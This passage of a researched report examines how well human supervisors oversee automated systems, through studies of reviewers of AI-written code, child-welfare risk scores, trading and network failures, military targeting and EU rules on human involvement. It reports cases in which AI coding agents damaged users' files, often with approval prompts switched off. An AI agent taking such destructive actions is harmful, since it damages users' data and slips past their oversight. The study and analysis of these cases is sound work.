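| Rightly removed | 950,000 | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,500 | 4,475 |

The platform has reversed 31% of the decisions that users appealed and 0.45% of all its removals. If it hid the appeal button and appeals fell by half, it would report half as many reversals even though it made the same number of mistakes. A high reversal rate may mean that a platform removes posts carelessly or that it is unusually willing to admit errors.

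To estimate the error rate, the platform would have to draw a random sample of its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, and have people judge them without seeing the original outcome. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. But if a platform calculates these by comparing its software's decisions with those of its ordinary moderators, a mistake that both make counts as a correct decision.

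### Less time and more approvals

Alert counts measure workload, but not how people's judgment changes as it grows. Frakes and Wasserman's study, which followed the same American patent examiners as their working conditions changed, provides better evidence. Examiners granted more patents, of lower average validity, after a promotion cut their time per application.

Following individual examiners rules out the explanation that lenient examiners hold the senior posts. A promotion brings experience and standing as well as a different time allowance, but experience is unlikely to make an examiner's patents less valid. The main limitation is that examiners spend hours on an application, so the size of the effect cannot be applied to analysts who spend minutes on an alert.

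Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to a machine's work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this among programmers who check code written by AI agents. An agent proposes a change to a software project, and a human reviewer approves it, requests changes or only comments. The data cover 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least ten such changes in public projects.

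Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews into ten groups by how many the reviewer had already done. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, but this probably exaggerates how much individuals changed. The description of the method suggests that the groups follow each reviewer's running count. If so, people who did only ten or twenty reviews are missing from the later groups, which consist of the busiest reviewers. Splitting each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half avoids most of this problem, and the approval rate then rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change.

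The median review time also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This was the time between the agent submitting a change and the reviewer responding, so a change that waited overnight and then received a ten-second glance would count as a long review. Because the measure doesn't separate reading from waiting, the increase doesn't rule out that reviewers grew careless.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the evidence best. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. The proposed changes did not get smaller. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

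All of this would also happen if the agents' code had improved. The agents' makers updated them during 2025, and a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on and more reason to approve. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time and found that experience mattered more, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together for each reviewer. They had no measure of code quality and accept that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. Settling this would require counting the faults that reviewers let through early and late in the period, or planting known faults and seeing who finds them.

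Approval prompts call for much faster decisions. Many coding agents request permission before they run a command on the user's computer, and some let the user turn these requests off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They judged that the user's role in reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, known as YOLO ("you only live once") mode. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed choice.

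These numbers do not show how many people switch the prompts off, because Zhong and colleagues started from reports of things that had gone wrong. Users who turned off the prompts without harm had little reason to write a report, and neither did users whose prompts had stopped an accident. The reports also do not show that automatic approval makes damage more likely, since that would require knowing how common automatic approval is among all users.

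A careful user might give up on approval prompts. According to Zhong and colleagues, a session can involve hundreds of requests, and each shows a command instead of its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. A user who reads every prompt attentively would still approve a harmful script, so the extra effort adds little protection.

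### When staff resisted a faulty score

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when software gave them wrong information. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. It later discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong values, often zeros, which made some of the scores shown to staff wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

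Staff did use the tool, which matters because staff who ignored it would also have been unaffected by its errors. Before they had the tool, they sent for investigation 58% of the cases that the model would have placed in its highest-risk group. Afterwards they sent 71%, although the share of all calls they sent for investigation stayed at about 45%.

The workers nevertheless departed from the score when it was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. The home visits that followed support their judgment. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

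Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a call in the highest-risk group, and they investigated 66% of those calls. They investigated a smaller share, 57%, of the calls that were in the group only because of the fault, but that still meant investigating more than half of the families who should not have been in the group.

The workers could question a wrong score without noticing the software fault. They had heard the call and could open the public records the model was meant to use, which the fault had not altered. If the caller's account and the family's history pointed to danger, a low score was one piece of evidence against several. The people in Green and Chen's experiment, who could not tell a good risk score from a bad one, had only a short description of each case. A fraud analyst who sees only the model's inputs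 is closer to their position, because a fault that corrupts those inputs will distort the score and mislead the analyst too.

The workers also had discretion, since the score was officially only one consideration and they could reject even the strongest recommendation with a supervisor's consent. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time to inspect the records also helped, but they do not report how many calls each worker handled. The 11,802 cases in their data average 11 to 23 a day for the whole county, depending on how much of the study period they cover. These figures exclude calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, but the total is still far below the 14,000 alerts a day at the supercomputing centre.

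Because this was an accident and not an experiment, nobody can say which of these conditions mattered most. The answer would affect how long the protection lasts. Staff hired before August 2016 had learned to read the records and decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would catch the same errors.

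## Case reports of failures faster than their supervisors

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could resist a wrong score because they knew other things about the family and had time to look up more. When something goes wrong, people who supervise trading software and computer networks often have neither the extra knowledge nor the time. Regulators and one company have reconstructed four such failures almost minute by minute, so readers can compare what the software did with what people could see at the time. The public record on military targeting, where mistakes can kill people, is mostly testimony and journalism.

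### The Flash Crash

Share prices in New York had been falling for much of 6 May 2010 on bad news about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against further falls. An E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades electronically on CME Group's exchange in Chicago.

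*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what followed. The asset manager had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. But volume can be high even when few people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds, starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

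The same asset manager had made a similar sale within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-Mini fell by more than 5%, including 1.7% in the last 15 seconds. At 2:45:28 CME's stop logic, a safeguard against cascades of falling prices, paused trading for five seconds without any human decision. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the asset manager's program kept selling until about 2:51.

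Individual shares took longer to recover, partly because many trading firms had set their software to stop if prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation before restarting it. On 6 May so many systems stopped that some shares had almost no genuine buyers left. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their value minutes earlier, some of them at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Waiting for a person's judgement was prudent for each firm, but the market as a whole was worse off when so many waited at once.

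People following events on a screen were also seeing outdated information. ForexLive (2010), a news site for currency traders, reported from the official investigations that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late. The worst 15 seconds in the futures market could be over before someone relying on those quotes saw share prices react.

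People still dispute the cause. CME Group (2010) responded that its markets had functioned properly and its automatic controls had worked as designed. It described the 75,000 contracts as legitimate hedging that made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were trading. CME had a commercial interest in the answer, and the second percentage is weak evidence because a program set to sell 9% of the volume will account for roughly 9% of it however much damage it does. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, thought that there was no single culprit, but that the program had sent an already nervous market "into shock".

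In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Economists who reconstructed the full record of orders thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, and found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data. They also warned that it is easy to mistake correlation for causation when so many things happen together.

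Who could have intervened depends on what caused the crash. If the selling program was the main cause, someone at the asset manager could have paused it when the price began to slide. If the crash came mainly from the way many firms' software reacted to each other, no supervisor at any one firm had the information or the power to prevent it.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to decisions Knight's staff had made years earlier.

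Knight's order router, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

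In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was to begin on 1 August. The new code used the same switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers, so the switch would still turn on Power Peg on the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

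The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, when an internal system began sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The SEC treats the e-mails as a missed opportunity to fix the fault, and an hour and a half would probably have been enough time to do so. But it does not report how many other automatic messages the same people received that morning. Ninety-seven e-mails about an obsolete function may have been much less conspicuous in a full inbox than they are to a reader who knows what happened next.

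When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending orders after the customers' requests were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the requests were complete but could not pass this on to the router. SMARS generated more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second on average.

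Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts and did not display the account's limit. It also lagged and showed inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. If these positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit within the first second. But the limit was not connected to any system that could stop orders, although Knight had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one of its trading groups.

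The technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers then activated Power Peg as well, and the losses grew faster. The repair was reasonable for people who blamed the new code, which was the only thing that had recently changed. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router and look for the cause afterwards.

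The SEC concludes that a second check of the installation could have prevented the event. That is plausible, though a second technician might also have missed the eighth server. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC's description of the fault is specific enough to be credible, but because the case settled, neither side had much reason to argue over how visible the warning signs were.

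### Citigroup

Staff at Knight had to find a fault that nobody had told them about, whereas at Citigroup the right person received the warnings before any order left the firm.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million to offset a client's transaction. Two British regulators investigated what happened next. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises their financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the times of the events.

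The trader normally had a choice of tools for building such a sale, but one was unavailable that day. At 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into the bank's order system and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of 349 sell orders worth $444 billion in total.

The trader did check the size of the order, but the field that should have displayed its value depended on an outside price feed, which was also unavailable. Instead of leaving the field blank, the software used a price of −1, multiplied it by 58 million, and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see that number for a sale, so the mistake got through, even though other fields on the screen contained the correct value.

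At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every warning that traders were allowed to override, without having to read the list first. Reading all 711 at five seconds each would have taken almost an hour. The warning about the basket's total value, which might have helped most, gave no figure because market data was missing. The trader chose to override. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but they appeared in the same list as the rest.

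A final pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader had the authority to stop but clicked "OK", so the human approval added no protection. The regulators' notices do not show why the trader didn't take in the figure. People who have clicked through many harmless warnings may stop reading them, and someone who has just confirmed the size of an order has little reason to check it again.

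Automatic controls removed most of the basket.

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $0.058 billion |
| What the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |
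| Still available to trade at that point | $24.6 billion |

The controls blocked about 94% of the basket, but the remaining orders were still worth more than 400 times what the trader had intended. The bank's New York desk had a hard limit on the total value of a basket that would have cancelled the entire sale, but nobody had installed it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. The bank had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident.

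The trader had also chosen a program that spread the sale over the rest of the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached it had sold after 14 minutes. Even these sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares within five minutes.

The people whose job was to watch for such errors did not stop the sale. The desk that normally monitored the bank's own orders had staff on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the sale began. The replacement desk normally dealt with outside clients. Within six seconds its monitoring system received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and the desk escalated none of them. When the market fell, its staff rang other trading desks and searched the news to find out why, while answering clients who were asking the same thing. They did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup.

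A third team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the replacement desk at 09:31, after the sale had ended, and followed up four hours later because it had received no reply.

The trader caught the mistake at 09:07 on a separate system that tracked the desk's overall risk. The trader expected to see a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it about £62 million.

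The risk system helped because it gave the trader an independent figure to compare with a definite expectation. The 711 warnings contained far more information but no single number that looked obviously wrong.

### Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other companies' websites and filters out harmful requests. Part of its software scores every request by how likely it is to have come from a program rather than a person. The scoring model needs a list of features to use, which Cloudflare updates every few minutes and copies to every machine on its network because attackers change their methods quickly. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) explains how one of these updates caused the company's worst outage since 2019.

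At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. As a side effect, the query that compiled the scoring software's list of features began returning duplicate rows, which doubled the size of the file. The software normally used about 60 features and crashed when it received a file with more than its limit of 200. The machines then began answering requests with error pages. Customer traffic showed its first errors at 11:28 according to the timeline in the company's post-mortem, or at 11:20 according to the post-mortem's text.

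An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, and an engineer was investigating a minute later. Finding the cause took about two hours, until 13:37.

The symptoms misled the engineers. The database change was being installed gradually, so a new file was faulty only if the query ran on an updated part of the database. Every five minutes the network could receive a good file and recover, or a bad one and fail again. Internal faults don't usually behave like this, but attacks may come in waves. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on separate equipment, then went down too. This turned out to be a coincidence, but some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both the network and the page. The company had also seen a recent series of very large attacks. Early repairs concentrated on a data store that depended on the failing software, because it was the first service to show symptoms.

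At 13:05, engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the fault. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24, tested an older one, and installed it everywhere by 14:30. Some services did not fully recover until 17:06.

Customers still had the authority to intervene, but most could not log in to the control panel to change their settings. The login page relied on a Cloudflare service that the same fault had disabled.

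Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages. Their system gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as automated, so websites that blocked bots may have turned away large numbers of real visitors. Without a crash to reveal the fault, a website owner might have mistaken the blocked requests for a successful defence against bots.

The post-mortem is Cloudflare's own account, and no regulator has checked it. But it is unusually candid about the staff's mistaken theory during the outage, which an outside investigator might have found hard to recover. Companies often publish the technical cause of an outage without describing such mistakes.

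### Military targeting

Nobody has published a comparable reconstruction of a targeting system in use. In April 2024, +972 Magazine (2024), an Israeli publication, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. The report relies on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the magazine shared their accounts with the *Guardian*, so a second newsroom could assess them.

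In an extract published by Common Dreams, an officer identified as B. said a person had to spend only a few seconds verifying each target. An extract in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) describes human reviews as a "rubber stamp" that could take as little as 20 seconds. According to the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), officers used that time to check that the marked person was male. Early in the war, the army did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence or thoroughly examine why the system had chosen someone.

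The magazine also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people it marked were not the people the army was looking for. Checking all 10,000 for 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, which a small team could do in a day. The check would find women marked by mistake, but it could not reveal that a man had no connection with an armed group. More reviewers doing the same check would not have changed this, because they would have needed other evidence about the person and time to weigh it.

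The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it says that its AI's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions about targets. The military has also denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. These statements do not fully rebut the officers' account, because a person can make the formal decision and still spend only 20 seconds on it. To settle the question, an independent investigator would need the system's logs, including the time spent on each target and the share that reviewers rejected. The testimony is serious evidence that some officers worked this way, but six people are too few to establish how the whole army worked.

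The US military uses the Maven Smart System to combine satellite images with other intelligence and to help staff find and choose targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how an army corps used the system. The corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. With Maven, about 20 people could reportedly match the output of a targeting team of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

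If those 20 people split 1,000 decisions equally over an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. This estimate is based on a goal and a staffing figure, not on combat records, and some decisions may be simple rejections. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in February 2024 that a person checks the result of every step involving AI. Without figures for how long the checks take and how many suggestions people reject, that assurance leaves open the same question as the Israeli military's.

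### Noticing, understanding and stopping

Judging by these cases, the earlier assumption that a supervisor of Visa's network could stop a fault within 90 seconds looks optimistic. If the supervisor took as long as Citigroup did to respond, nearly seven million payments would go through, instead of 700,000.

| Case | Time until the main harm stopped | What people lacked | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
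| Flash Crash (futures) | About 4½ minutes | Current prices, and control over the market as a whole | An automatic five-second pause |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | The cause, and a rule for when to disconnect | Knight's staff |
| Citigroup | About 14 minutes | A clear warning, and a link between the falling market and the bank's own orders | The trader |
| Cloudflare | About 3 hours | The cause | Engineers, by restoring an old file |

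Staff often noticed a failure quickly, then spent most of the time working out its cause. Knight's senior staff saw the positions at the opening of the market, and Cloudflare had an engineer at work within minutes. At Citigroup and Cloudflare, people looked for an external cause while their own software was producing the problem. This mistake is more likely when a dashboard shows only the effect, such as falling prices or failed requests. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have shown at once that 212 orders had turned into millions, even if nobody knew why.

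Staff do not always need to understand a fault before they stop it. Knight's team could have disconnected the router first and found the missing code later. Doing so would have interrupted service to customers, and somebody would have been held responsible if the positions had turned out to be legitimate. The SEC does not report that anyone forbade them to disconnect it, but it does report that the firm had given them no guidance, which in practice can have much the same effect. Cloudflare's engineers had a harder problem because they could not switch off the harmful part until they knew which part it was, and switching off everything would have made the outage total.

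The same design can produce too many warnings and too little information. Citigroup's trader had 711 warnings but lacked one usable figure. By contrast, the team that watched for disorderly trading had a filter that kept its screen manageable by hiding 226 of 234 alerts. Showing that team every alert might have overloaded it as well. One alert that grouped the suspended orders and gave their combined value would have served the trader and the team better. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an incident in May 2018 in which the same bank's monitoring tool did not rank alerts by size or link related orders. Staff worked through the alerts in sequence and saw a rejected sell order too late, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

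These explanations depend on hindsight. An investigator who knows how a failure ended can pick out the e-mail, the alert or the missing limit that would have prevented it, but staff had to notice it among everything else that was happening. The cases also can't show how often a weakness leads to harm, because that requires a count of the times when it caused none. If Cloudflare's feature file goes out every five minutes, it goes out about 105,000 times a year, and post-mortems cover only the failures. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, but two outages in three weeks don't give a failure rate either.

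Reports of successful interventions are even harder to find. CME's stop logic paused trading 77 times in 2010, eight of them in equity futures, but only the pause on 6 May became famous. If a technician at another broker noticed an odd e-mail and repaired a server before the market opened, there would have been no loss, investigation or report. Published cases therefore overrepresent supervisors' failures, and nobody can use them to estimate what share of faults supervisors catch.

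Even failures that cost millions can stay out of public view. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when its software mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Two years later, the SEC described the incident in an order as background to a loss about 60 times larger.

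## What the law counts as human involvement

Lawmakers have had to decide whether clicking to approve a computer's decision counts as human involvement. The Citigroup trader who clicked "OK" on $196 billion of orders had formally approved them, and an employee who accepts a computer's decision on a loan or a dismissal may do no more than that. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

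A website's choice of advertisement will normally be too trivial to qualify. A declined card is probably too trivial as well if the customer has another one, but a block on someone's only account might qualify. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example that qualifies.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, even though the article uses the word "right". A company can therefore break it even if nobody complains. Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as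 something a law may authorise, so payment law could cover a bank that refuses a transfer in milliseconds.

The prohibition therefore does not apply when a person really makes the decision. Where an exception applies, there may be no human involvement until after the decision, and then only if the customer asks for it.

### When a score is already the decision

Lenders often buy scores from another company, which makes it harder to say who decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the result to banks. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA about a woman the Court calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information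 and its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court in Wiesbaden, and the judges asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

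The CJEU was partly concerned about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have it.

Under the ruling, a loan officer's signature at the end of the process is not enough to take a credit score outside Article 22. The ruling does not ban credit scores, since one of the exceptions may apply. The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, so it is unclear whether the article covers lenders who follow the score less often than in "almost all cases".

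An agreement rate alone, such as the one for VioGén in Spain, does not show how strongly staff rely on a score. Their decisions when the score is wrong, as in Allegheny County, are better evidence. A lender could also have loan officers decide some applications before they see the score.

### More than a token gesture

European data protection authorities say in their joint guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turns this into questions an employer can ask about its own staff. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

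Under the draft, it matters a great deal whether reviewers can use information that the software lacks. A fraud model may flag an enormous payment that a person would recognise as a misplaced comma, or an address field left empty because the address is protected. An algorithm that marks a warehouse worker as a poor performer for clocking in late may have no record of the worker's dentist's appointment. If a reviewer sees only what the software saw and cannot ask for more, the decision may still count as solely automated.

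Reviewers must also be able to overrule the software, and must do so when necessary. Polish employment advisers formally had that power, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that a trainer who had helped design their system warned them not to correct its results because the ministry would check. An organisation that looked only at its written policy would have missed this warning.

The draft is less definite about how long a review should take. It says that less time makes a review less meaningful, but that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. It includes questions about how long reviewers usually have, how many cases they assess in a day and whether they must meet a daily minimum. A regulator could use the answers to argue that 20 seconds was too little for a dismissal, but the draft doesn't tell employers how much time would be enough.

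The draft suggests counting how often reviewers reject the software's result, but only as a starting point for further investigation. It also suggests inserting deliberately wrong results to see whether reviewers notice, and having reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. But reviewers who feel watched because of these checks may become less willing to challenge the software.

### The fine on Uber

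On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had monitored how drivers behaved and how passengers rated them. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from France's data protection authority, the software deactivated accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently when ratings were too low. The statement reports a finding of "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions were significant because a driver with a deactivated account could not earn money through Uber.

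The case started in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers in France. The Dutch authority took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, and it examined incidents from 2018 to 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations.

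Uber rejects the decision. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. Uber said it usually suspended drivers only briefly for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete, and never made these suspensions permanent without human review. It also denied that software had ever permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings.

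Records of who closed each account, and when, should settle the dispute about permanent deactivations. But for temporary ones, a later review by a person does not contradict the finding that software imposed the suspension. Uber's best argument on temporary suspensions is that a short one does not affect a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. That may be true of an hour on a quiet morning, but it would be hard to argue that about a week without income.

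Uber also called the fine disproportionate and said that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe because of low ratings. That number is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers one year of five and leaves out everyone suspended over suspected fraud. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, below the maximum of 4%.

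Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that the courts had not made a final decision. The appeal could well change the outcome. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled in court or were being contested.

Even if the fine stands, it may not show how much human involvement the law requires. Hunton (2026), a law firm, describes the finding as a lack of "meaningful" involvement, but the CNIL says no person was involved at all, which makes it an easy case. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a harder one in April 2023, in which Uber employees had taken part in dismissing drivers over suspected fraud. The court found their role hardly more than symbolic.

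The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would rewrite Article 22, according to PPC Land, replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. It would also make clear that software may do so even if a person could have made the decision. This would make the contract exception easier to use, because a company could no longer lose simply for having staff who could have made the decision. Uber would still have had to show that the deactivations were necessary for its contracts with drivers. The rewrite was still a proposal when the Dutch authority announced the fine.

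### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with the design of systems as well as individual decisions. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision as amended up to 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must build them in or specify what the organisation using it should do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

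- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is modest. A provider could satisfy its wording with a warning in the manual, although Bahner and colleagues found that warnings worked less well than letting people experience an automated aid's mistakes.

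An overseer who sees only totals on a dashboard can make little use of the power to override individual results. A stop button helps more, but Article 14 does not require a rule for when to press it, and Knight Capital's staff had no such rule. The words "safe state" in the article also matter, because a complete halt of a network like Cloudflare's would itself be an outage.

Article 14 requires people to approve individual results in only one situation. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match may do the most harm in these areas.

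The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article also leaves the organisation free to organise its own resources for carrying out the provider's oversight measures. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, but a court might still decide that someone with an impossible workload cannot oversee a system "effectively" or lacks the necessary support.

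According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, credit scoring and decisions about workers, so it would probably cover a system that deactivates drivers. It leaves out software for detecting financial fraud, so the model scoring the woman's €900 transfer would not have to meet Article 14. The Act also excludes systems that armed forces use only for military purposes.

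### Approval, supervision and review on request

A stricter rule is due sooner for drivers and couriers. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive of 2024 into national law. The directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

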